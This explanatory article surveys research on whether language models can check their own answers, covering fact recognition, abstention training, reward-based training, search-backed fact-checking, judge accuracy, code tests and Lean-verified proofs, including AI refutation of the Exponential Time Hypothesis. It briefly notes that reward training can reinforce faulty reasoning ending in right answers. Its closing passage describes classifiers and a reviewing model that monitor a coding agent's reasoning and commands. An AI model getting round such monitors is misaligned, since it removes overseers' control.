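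$$\text{gap}=\frac{A\,a}{A\,a+(1-A)\,b}-A$$

Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the model accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 80% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 20 percentage points over the full set. If the model accepts the same share of right and wrong answers, the gap is zero, however many it rejects.

On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2 was right 8.8% of the time, and filtering raised this to 25.8%. Like the logic puzzles described earlier, Sudoku grids are easier to check than to complete. But filtering did not improve the results of the smaller Qwen-2 models, so a check that is easy in principle can still be too hard for a particular model.

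On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, the gap was below one percentage point for every model. The largest Qwen-2 model was right 41.5% of the time, and filtering added 0.3 points. Song and colleagues suggest that a model can answer such a question only if it has learned the fact, so checking adds little.

Mathematical proofs are harder to check than Sudoku grids because each step needs its own justification. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 1,860 steps in solutions to recent competition problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. When the models judged their own solutions, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right. This comparison makes the models look better at checking than they are, because if six of a solution's ten steps are right, a checker that approves everything also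 judges six of the ten correctly.

A fairer measure averages a checker's accuracy on right steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a checker that approves everything scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 86.5% across all the solutions, which is good evidence that it could find real errors. GPT-4.1 scored 56%, and its results imply that it caught only about 14% of the wrong steps. Weaker checkers mostly failed by approving nearly everything.

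### Teaching models invented facts

With benchmarks of real facts, researchers can't tell how often each fact appeared in a model's training data. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, avoided this problem by inventing 150 facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari. They trained models on ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They used two models from each of four open families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and one with 11 to 14 billion.

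The researchers tested the models with questions not included in the training. They tested production by asking for the cure, and recognition by proposing a true or false cure and asking whether it was correct. They also asked whether it was incorrect, so that a model couldn't do well just by agreeing. They used control questions, such as whether Hoibalbali cures malaria, to check whether the model had merely started to associate the new name with any disease.

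In every family and at both sizes, the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. At some points in training, a model judged proposed cures with accuracy well above chance but almost never produced the correct one itself. The gap usually closed with more training, though Phi-4 Mini, the smaller Phi model, still had a gap at the end. The training loss fell steadily throughout and did not indicate when the gap opened or closed.

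One possible explanation is that a model can recognise a fact from a memory too weak to produce it. Suppose training has raised the probability of "Hoibalbali" after the question from one in a billion to one in a hundred. The model will still nearly always name another drug. But it now gives Hoibalbali a far higher probability than a random alternative, and it could use that difference to answer yes or no.

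Recognition also lasted longer than production. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed. Recognition declined more slowly and then levelled off, remaining higher in the larger models and in those that had trained longer on the facts.

The researchers then replaced the old answer with a new one in all the training sentences and continued training. The models soon gave only the new answer when asked for the fact, but when asked to judge answers, they still accepted both the old one and the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new sentences indicated that the old answer was wrong, and real news often leaves this out too. For example, an article about a company's new chief executive may not mention the previous one. A model in this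 state could approve an outdated answer that it would no longer give.

Some of the invented facts may exaggerate this problem, since a disease can have two cures. A test with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs, avoids the ambiguity because only one song holds each position in a given week. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten. The effect was strongest for songs one week away. This fits the multi-verse account, but a model that had learned the song's position and only its approximate date would make the same mistake.

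All the invented facts came in short, clear sentences, and the models had already finished their main training. Davidson and colleagues think the gap would be larger with ordinary text, where facts are less concentrated. They tested this indirectly by asking commercial models about stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For old or little-discussed events, the models could neither produce nor recognise the facts. For events with more coverage, they could recognise facts they couldn't reliably produce, and for those with the most coverage, they could do both.

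### A disputed basketball score

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who disagree about the final score of a professional basketball game in 2013. Alice is right. For games from that period, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time when asked directly. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If Alice and Bob ask it to judge each of their scores separately, it can accept only Alice's, only Bob's, both or neither.

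| Alice's true score | Bob's false score | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Rejected | 0.80 × 0.88 | 70.4% |
| Rejected | Accepted | 0.20 × 0.12 | 2.4% |
| Accepted | Accepted | 0.80 × 0.12 | 9.6% |
| Rejected | Rejected | 0.20 × 0.88 | 17.6% |

When GPT 5.4 accepts exactly one of the two scores, it is Alice's about 97% of the time. The multiplication assumes that the two judgments are independent, which they may not be. Even if they aren't, the chance that it accepts only Alice's score must be between 68% and 80%, given these acceptance and rejection rates.

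The comparison with direct questions is less simple, because a random guess at a basketball score is almost never right, while a random yes or no is right half the time. The false scores were also true ones altered by up to ten points, so a model that remembered only which team won could reject some of them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, found an extreme case of such shortcuts. They trained a small model to choose between the answers in TruthfulQA v2, a test of common misconceptions, without showing it the questions. It chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

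Raising the models' reasoning setting from low to medium did not close the gap. The table shows Davidson and colleagues' results, averaged over the market, basketball and lottery questions.

| Model | Reasoning | Produced the right answer | Accepted true statements | Rejected false statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | low | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 | medium | 45% | 90% | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | low | 30% | 71% | 54% |
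| GPT 5.4 mini | medium | 31% | 91% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | low | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | 64% | 86% | 84% |

With more reasoning, the GPT models agreed more often with both true and false statements. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT 5.4 mini accepted 57% of the false statements, which would make it a poor fact-checker.

### Why the two studies disagree

Davidson and colleagues explain the lack of a gap between recognising and producing facts on Natural Questions by saying that the gap closes once a fact has appeared often enough in a model's training data. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen-2 model got fewer than half of those questions right. If it were, the model would have to have learned some of the facts thoroughly and almost nothing of the others, with few in between.

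The source of the wrong answers may matter more. Song and colleagues had each model judge its own answers, while Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the false ones. A model already assigns a high probability to its own errors, so they should be harder for it to reject than an arbitrary change to a score.

GPT 5.4 produces the right basketball score half the time. Suppose it then judged each score it produced. If it rejected its own errors as readily as it rejects the altered scores, about 87% of the scores it accepted would be right. If it accepted its errors as often as it accepts true scores, only 50% would be right. Davidson and colleagues did not test this kind of filtering. Their results show that a model can often recognise a fact it can't reliably produce, which is useful to someone who already has a candidate answer, but they don't show that it can reliably catch its own mistakes.

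### Training a model to test its answers

Models can nevertheless learn to do some checking. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, describe a method called VeriFY, which trains a model on written examples of checking. Asking an untrained model to revise its answer relies on whatever checking ability it already has. VeriFY also teaches it when to decline. The researchers build each example in five stages:

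1. The model answers a trivia question.
2. A more capable model writes a test question about the same fact, for example by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the test question without seeing its first answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the test question and its answer in view.
5. A judge model decides whether the first and second answers agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

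VeriFY teaches a model to abstain when its answers disagree, rather than trust the second answer. In one example, the model is asked who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and it says Dwight Eisenhower. Asked which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, it says Harry Truman, and it says Truman again when it returns to the original question. Truman is correct, but the example ends with the model declining to answer because its answers disagreed.

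The researchers discarded examples in which agreement was misleading, such as those where the model gave the same wrong answer twice. The model therefore never trained on cases where it confidently approved an error. But discarding these cases doesn't teach it to recognise them, and it may still consistently repeat false claims after training.

#### Leaving the false answers out of the loss

Ordinary training on the *Peanuts* example would make every part of it more probable, including the false statement about Eisenhower. VeriFY prevents this by masking, which means leaving some tokens out of the training loss. If the example has stages $s_1,\dots,s_K$, and $H_j=1$ marks a stage that contains a false answer, the simplest version of the loss is

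$$L=-\sum_{j:\,H_j=0}\;\sum_{t\in s_j}\log P(t\mid \text{everything before } t)$$

The false answer stays in the model's input, so the model can learn what to write after such a mistake, but the loss doesn't reward producing the mistake. A stricter version, span masking, excludes from the loss everything up to and including the last false answer.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-9B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. "Refusal training" teaches a model to decline questions it previously got wrong. With "repeated sampling", the model answers a question several times and declines if the answers disagree.

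| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0% | 22.0% | 0.9% |
| Refusal training | 64.3% | 6.9% | 28.8% |
| Repeated sampling | 74.0% | 11.3% | 14.6% |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5% | 6.6% | 22.9% |
| VeriFY, false answers masked | 74.3% | 9.7% | 16.0% |
| VeriFY, span masking | 74.7% | 10.0% | 15.3% |

With span masking, wrong answers fell from 22.0% to 10.0%, while right ones fell only from 77.0% to 74.7%, so the model avoided about five errors for every right answer it lost. It would still score lower than the original model on a test that counts only right answers. If the test also subtracted a point for each wrong answer, span masking would raise the score from 55.0 to 64.7 per hundred questions.

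VeriFY had a small advantage over repeated sampling for this model, but it needs only one run per question and did much better than repeated sampling on some other models. With Llama-3.1-8B, repeated sampling cut right answers from 79.9% to 58.4%, while VeriFY lowered them only to 75.8%.

The results support masking, but they don't clearly confirm the reason for it. If training on false answers had made the model repeat them, the version without masking should have given more wrong answers. It gave fewer, because it declined more often. The unmasked version may have learned to begin with a false answer and then contradict it, which would lead it to decline questions it could have answered.

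The examples also seem to work best when the model being trained generated the answers in them. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples made with Gemma-2-9B, it almost never declined to answer. They suggest that model families represent uncertainty differently. Training with VeriFY on TriviaQA alone did carry over to other question sets. On HotpotQA, the share of Gemma-2-9B's attempted answers that were right rose from 44% to 54% with span masking, but the model declined about 18% of the questions it had previously got right.

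### Rewarding right answers

The main method for training reasoning models doesn't require anyone to write examples of checking. A model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with the known solution. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In a common version, called GRPO, an attempt counts as good or bad relative to the others in its group:

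$$\text{advantage}_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and *s* is its standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

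Training that rewards correct answers can teach a model to recheck its work, because the reward applies to everything the model wrote. Suppose one attempt at 17 × 24 adds 340 and 78 to get 418, and stops. Another makes the same mistake, then continues "wait, 17 × 4 is 68" and ends with 408. The grader rewards only the second attempt, so training makes all of its text more probable, including the correction. If attempts that contain checks succeed more often than others, checks become more common.

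For the same reason, training can reinforce useless or faulty reasoning that happens to end in the right answer. Pandit and colleagues stress that a correct final answer doesn't show that the steps before it are sound. Some visible rechecking also seems to have little effect, given the earlier finding that most reflection in reasoning models only confirms their first complete answer. Mathematics still suits this training because a model can redo a calculation and find an inconsistency on the page, whereas it can seldom detect a wrong date this way.

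### Whether reasoning helps a model remember

Reasoning helps with simple facts, though apparently not mainly through checking. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared models with reasoning on and off. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 20.6% of the time without reasoning and about 28% with it. The gains were no larger on questions that needed several steps, so breaking a question into parts doesn't explain them.

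To test whether the content of the reasoning mattered, the researchers replaced it with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was still 26.2%. For example, the model said without reasoning that Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame in 2019, but gave the correct year, 2018, after the filler. The extra tokens give the network more computation before it answers, even if they contain no information.

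Recalling related facts also helps the model answer correctly. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when its reasoning was switched off, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. Gekhman and colleagues then removed the answer from this list and gave the model the rest, and it answered correctly with reasoning off. Filler text of similar length did not help.

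But the model can also recall false facts in its reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Much of this difference could arise because hard questions lead to both more false facts and more wrong answers. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, though, those with false facts were still less often right. A model that checked these facts reliably might avoid some of the errors, but the experiment did not measure how often the model tried to check them.

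These gains don't contradict the findings of Davidson and colleagues, who compared low and medium reasoning, because most of the benefit may come from the first short stretch of reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues found that adding more filler eventually made recall worse.

Reasoning helps most when the model has already stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that reasoning models recovered 40% to 65% of facts they had stored but could not state directly, and fewer than 20% of those they had not stored. Existing training may not make full use of the ability to recall facts by reasoning. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall, although they needed no such prompt for mathematics. It also found that rewarding correct answers to trivia questions could improve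 their recall.

Rewarding correct answers can improve a model's recall even when it writes no reasoning. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three open models to give short factual answers directly, rewarding each answer only for being correct. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B.

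| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| Natural Questions | 30.2 | 46.4 |
| PopQA | 23.5 | 31.4 |
| SimpleQA | 5.4 | 4.7 |

The training seems to have made stored facts easier to reach without adding new ones. On Natural Questions, the trained models did about as well with one or two attempts as the originals did with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the difference nearly disappeared. In the invented case where a model gives Sydney a probability of 0.6 and Canberra 0.3, such training might put Canberra first. Yang and colleagues don't identify what changes inside the network to make facts outside the training questions easier to reach.

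This improves the first answer, but no visible step checks it. The improvement also depends on right answers appearing during training, which probably explains the failure on SimpleQA, where the original model was right only about one time in twenty. The reward gave no credit for "I don't know", so it still favoured guessing.

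## Experiments with outside evidence, code and proof checkers

A model can't recall a fact it never learned, and when it checks an answer against its own memory, it may fail to catch a mistake stored there. Evidence from outside the model can help with both problems. A person or another model still has to read a web page and judge whether it supports the answer. Running a program or checking a proof with a proof checker gives a definite result, but for a narrower range of questions.

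### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most systems that check a finished answer against sources split it into claims, retrieve evidence for each one, judge whether the evidence supports it, and revise or withhold unsupported claims. Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, trace parts of this method to earlier projects. FActScore (2023) breaks a text into small factual claims and reports the share that outside evidence supports, but doesn't correct unsupported claims. RARR (2023) searches for evidence about a model's claims and rewrites the unsupported ones, changing as little as possible. SAFE (2024) scores long answers using web searches.

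Suppose a model writes: "Canberra is the capital of Australia. Walter Burley Griffin won the competition to design it, and Parliament has met there since 1913." The first two claims are true, but the third is false. Parliament moved to Canberra in 1927, and 1913 is the year the city got its name. The table shows what happens to the false claim at each step of the process.

| Step | Successful result | Possible failure |
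|---|---|---|
| Split | The list includes "Parliament has met in Canberra since 1913" | The list contains only the claims about the capital and Griffin |
| Retrieve | A page on the history of Parliament | A page on the naming ceremony of 1913 |
| Judge | The page contradicts the claim | The judge sees "Canberra" and "1913" together and accepts the claim |
| Revise | "1913" becomes "1927" | The system deletes the whole sentence, including the true claim about Griffin |

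Even if every step works, the source may be wrong. If a page wrongly gives 1913 as the date of Parliament's move, a perfectly careful judge will approve a claim that repeats that date.

If each of the four steps succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, the system would correct only about 66% of false claims. It could also wrongly change true claims. For example, it might remove Griffin's name after finding a page that credits the design to his wife, Marion Mahony Griffin, who worked on it with him.

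### Searching before writing

A chatbot with web search usually collects sources first and then writes, and nothing requires it to compare the finished sentences with those sources. This is often enough for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of the test's reference answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

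Fan and colleagues built a harder test from 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. The tested model had to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looked up a sample of those claims. For programming, the judge instead looked for packages and functions that don't exist. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed the check or, for programming, the percentage of answers with at least one failure.

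| Model | Web search | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | no | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | yes | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

A claim fails if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it, so a true statement with a poor citation also counts as a failure. The 84% for Opus is therefore not the share of its statements that were false.

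Search greatly reduced failures on research and medicine, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus with programming. Reasoning affected GPT-5.2's legal answers more than search did. With reasoning and search both off, 46.4% of its legal claims failed.

Search was much better at preventing bad references than at preventing unsupported claims. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus. But with search on, the source still failed to support 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Opus's. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said the test covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Part of the problem was that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research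 papers are available mainly as PDFs.

A check after writing might catch many of these claims, since it can compare a specific sentence with the full source. But Fan and colleagues used their judge only to score answers, not to correct them, so the trial measures only the benefit of search. They also sampled at most five claims from each answer, so the trial doesn't show whether search made the models leave out useful content.

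Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in first answers appeared again in later answers in the same conversation. In programming, failures became less common as the conversation went on, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions that didn't require long answers or citations. Models often declined to answer questions about invented artworks and papers, but they were more likely to guess about real, obscure ones. This fits the mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which a familiar name suppresses the tendency to decline. A system that searches only when the model shows signs of uncertainty may therefore fail to search when a name is familiar but the model has little other information about it.

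### Correcting news summaries after writing

Xie and Ni tested a check that does correct the finished text. They used 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a small error, such as a changed name, date or number. Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model extracted the claims and wrote a search query for each. The evidence was the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five short extracts from web pages.

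Two other models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-Chat, rated from 0 to 1 how strongly the evidence contradicted each claim. If the average rating was above 0.5, Qwen-Plus rewrote the claim with as few changes as possible. The process could repeat up to three times.

The system left the 43 correct summaries unchanged, but it also left most of the errors in the 57 false ones. On a factuality scale from 0 to 100, the false summaries' average rose only from 67 to 69. A separate program estimated how far each summary implied a correct reference summary. The false ones scored 21 before the check and 25 after it, while the correct ones scored 84. If a successful repair raises a summary from 21 to 84, this gain is equivalent to repairing three or four of the 57.

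Xie and Ni attribute the small overall gain, from 81 to 82, to many summaries already being correct. That can't explain why the false ones hardly improved. The averaging rule may be part of the reason. If one model rates the contradiction at 0.9 and the other at 0.05, the average is 0.475 and the claim stays as it is. The 2,000-character limit may also have hidden the relevant passage in longer articles.

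Xie and Ni compare their system's score of 82 with a score of 60 for RARR using the Bing search engine. But the RARR figure comes from another study, and their own summaries already scored 81 without any correction, so nearly all of the 22-point difference was already there. When they replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama-3.3-70B, the system made no edits, yet none of the measures they compared differed by more than two points.

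Three human raters gave a more favourable result. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the factual reliability of 50 summaries at an average of 3.72 before the check and 4.08 after it. This gain is hard to reconcile with the small number of repairs. It totals 18 points over the 50 summaries, which would take at least five repairs even if each one raised a summary from 1 to 5. Judging by the automatic scores, there were only three or four repairs in the whole set of 100.

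The check took about 60 seconds per summary and could require tens of calls to language models. That might be acceptable for a published article, but it is a lot of time and computation for so few corrections. The trial shows that a cautious check can leave correct text unchanged, but not that adding more sources and judges will catch most errors.

### How accurate the automatic judges are

SAFE has a model write five search queries for each claim, one after another, and then decide whether the results support the claim. The search service returns short extracts instead of full pages. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can therefore reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one when an extract is ambiguous. Their judge downloads web pages and PDFs, selects up to about 1,500 words of relevant text, and stops searching when it has enough evidence.

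To test the judges, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the students' final labels, and how often the students agreed with each other. OpenAI's search agent is a model that chooses what to search for and read.

| Comparison | Whether the reference is correct | Whether it supports the claim |
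|---|---|---|
| One student and the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI's search agent and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| Fan and colleagues' judge and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three judges agreed with the students about whether a reference was correct more often than the students agreed with each other. The judges did worse at deciding whether the source supported the claim, and most of the writing models' errors were claims that their sources didn't support. Fan and colleagues' judge took about as long as the search agent and cost about a third as much.

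As in Pandit and colleagues' test of proof checking, these percentages can make a judge that nearly always gives the same verdict look better than it is. Without search, Fan and colleagues' judge found that 83.9% of Opus's claims about research papers lacked support, so a program that rejected every claim would have agreed with the judge that often.

A judge with 88% agreement could still be useful for correcting text. Suppose an answer set contains 1,000 claims, 300 of them unsupported, and the judge is wrong about 12% of each kind. It would flag 264 unsupported claims and 84 supported ones. Deleting everything it flagged would reduce the unsupported share from 30% to about 6%, but would also remove 12% of the supported claims. A real judge may err more often on one kind than the other, which would change both figures.

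The calculation also assumes that the judge's mistakes don't depend on which model wrote the answer. If the writer and the judge misread the same passage in the same way, the judge will approve the writer's mistake. Two judges that each miss 20% of false claims will both miss only 4% if their errors are independent, but 20% if they miss the same ones. Xie and Ni chose models from different companies because, they argue, models from the same family share errors. They didn't test a jury from a single family to measure the effect.

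Fan and colleagues used GPT-5-mini as the judge, including for other GPT-5 models. If the judge made the same misreadings as those models, it could have made them look better than they were, though its access to the source text should limit the problem. Opus with search still had the lowest failure rate overall, so any such bias was not large enough to put GPT-5.2 ahead.

### Running the code

Running a program shows whether it can import a package, so no judge is needed. One of Fan and colleagues' examples of programming errors is a call to `pandas.read_jsonl`, which produces an error message when run because the Python library pandas has no such function. Fan and colleagues used a model with web search to look for such errors because they had to assess whole answers, which may contain installation instructions as well as code.

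A program can also run without an error and give the wrong result, so programmers write tests that compare its output with known answers. Suppose a model writes a function that treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function would pass tests for 2023, 2024 and 2000. It is wrong about 1900, because years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

A function that treats every fourth year as a leap year gets only one year wrong between 1900 and 2099, which is 1900. Ten tests on years chosen at random from that period would miss the error about 95% of the time. A programmer who knows the full rule would test 1900 at once, so the choice of tests matters more than their number. If the model writes its own tests using the same wrong rule, it may list 1900 as a leap year there too, and the faulty function will then pass.

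### What a proof checker establishes

A theorem usually covers infinitely many cases, so no number of tests can prove it. Mathematicians instead read the proof, which is slow and not always reliable. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow says he assumes that a new proof is wrong until it convinces him. For some famous results, he gave up on understanding every step and trusted the authors and other readers.

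Peer review can miss a flawed proof, even on a major open problem. In 2025, *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to prove P ≠ NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the argument fell far short of a proof because it made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. Written proofs by AI also depend on reviewers who can miss errors. When OpenAI attempted ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

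Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and results already proved. In Lean, the unwarranted assumption in the 2025 article would have needed its own proof, or it would have appeared as an extra condition or axiom.

This strictness makes formal proofs laborious. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow discusses a standard proof about randomised algorithms. One step needs the quantity

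$$n^k\,2^{-n}$$

to be less than 1, where *n* is the length of the input and *k* is a fixed number. With *k* = 3, this is false for every *n* from 2 to 9. A paper can leave those short inputs unmentioned, but Lean requires a separate argument for them. Another step, that a computer can carry out some simple operations on bits quickly, was so obvious to Fortnow that he had left it out of his written proof. It is very complicated to formalise.

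Lean can't establish that a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers in Lean gives 0. A formula copied from a textbook that uses ordinary subtraction may therefore state something different in Lean, and the kernel will accept a valid proof of that different statement. Definitions can cause larger problems. If a definition of running time failed to count some of the work, a proof that an algorithm is fast could be valid even though the algorithm is slow.

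Reading the statement is still much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes an earlier OpenAI release that included a file listing twelve main results, with their formal statements and the axioms each one used. A reader could check the translation into Lean by reading those twelve statements instead of 249 pages. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", and human peer review had not yet begun.

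A dependable checker also makes it practical to search through many bad attempts for a good one. Suppose a model makes 500 attempts at a formal proof and five are right. A judge that errs 12% of the time would approve about four right proofs and 59 wrong ones, and experts would have to read them all to find the right ones. Lean would approve only the five. Most factual claims have no comparable checker, so generating more candidates also gives the judge more chances to approve a false one.

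### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models from two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a logic puzzle like those in Stav and colleagues' experiments can be solved when each condition involves three variables. With *n* variables, trying every combination of true and false takes up to 2ⁿ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

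Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input, using 14 million tokens of output, roughly the length of a hundred novels. Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI announced its own model's refutation on October 26, before Anthropic's paper was public. Both companies produced Lean proofs.

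Fortnow explains OpenAI's result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For a puzzle with *n* variables and *m* conditions, the algorithm takes time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\;2^{\,O\left(n\,\frac{\log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}\right)}$$

Here *O* hides fixed constants. The hypothesis requires the exponent to stay above *cn* for some fixed *c*. In the new algorithm, the fraction multiplying *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* however small *c* is. The decline is very slow. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 0.66 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰ and still 0.13 when *n* is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

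The formal proof in Lean covers a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, so support for the paper's bound depends on the written proof. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, checked whether the formal statement expressed the intended result. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, he concluded that it did and that the weaker bound was still enough to refute the hypothesis. He did not assess the proof. This division of labour suits Lean because its kernel checks the steps, leaving a person to check the statement.

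Szeider also calculated that the algorithm behind the paper's main bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so no computer could store a puzzle large enough to benefit. A casual reader would not learn about this limit from the theorem or from Lean. The theorem is correct, but the discovery would not speed up real software. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the algorithm will never beat the methods that programs already use for such puzzles.

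Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali added a different kind of check by posting simpler proofs within days, which let specialists see why the result holds. OpenAI also arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams to study its proof. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI describes its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

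People can therefore know that a theorem is true before anybody fully understands its proof. In 2016, the quantum computing researcher Henry Yuen left open a problem that OpenAI later solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof was correct, partly because of its Lean formalisation, but expected to need time to understand it.

### How new the proofs are

The refutation is strong evidence against the idea that language models only repeat common statements from their training text. For 27 years, researchers had assumed the hypothesis when proving that other problems were hard. A model that repeated the usual view would have written that 3-SAT probably needs exponential time. The problem was open, so there was no published solution to copy.

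The models relied partly on existing methods. Anthropic's paper cites 92 works on subjects from tensor networks to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. Yuen noted that OpenAI's proof in his field starts where his own paper stopped and uses further techniques to get past the limits of his method. A new combination of known methods can still prove a new theorem, as it often does in human proofs.

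The same question came up in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used existing tools that apparently had not been applied to this problem before. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought that people had probably made less progress because they believed the conjecture was true. According to noze, independent mathematicians checked the proof by hand and wrote a 19-page companion paper.

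The published successes also come from a much larger number of attempts. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, but Fortnow reports in *Open No More* (2026) that the company's AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Even that rate is remarkable for major open problems, but an assistant that succeeded this often and always claimed to have a proof would be wrong more than 90% of the time. How much a reader can trust a new proof therefore depends heavily on whether a person or a program such as Lean has checked it.

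In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow notes that the question of whether P equals NP remained open in December 2026, after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He still expects a solution to P versus NP to require new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But he admits that he was far too cautious in 2022, when he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs and verifying them. He did not imagine that within five years it would find the proofs itself.

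## What deployed systems check and how often they still err

Most people who use a language model ask a chatbot about topics such as medicines, news or holidays, and no proof checker exists for such answers. But as Bender points out, products contain parts other than the model. Companies describe some of these parts in launch posts and in system cards, documents that report a model's tests and safeguards.

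### Between the draft and the screen

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that training teaches the company's reasoning models to "recognize their mistakes" before they answer. The model rechecks its work in its written reasoning and controls how much rechecking it does. It can also search the web or run code.

The separate safeguards described in the card mostly check for danger. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, make it harder to get harmful help from the model. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model reviews certain commands before they run and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. When the model uses tools, other classifiers examine its reasoning and actions and can stop unauthorised activity.

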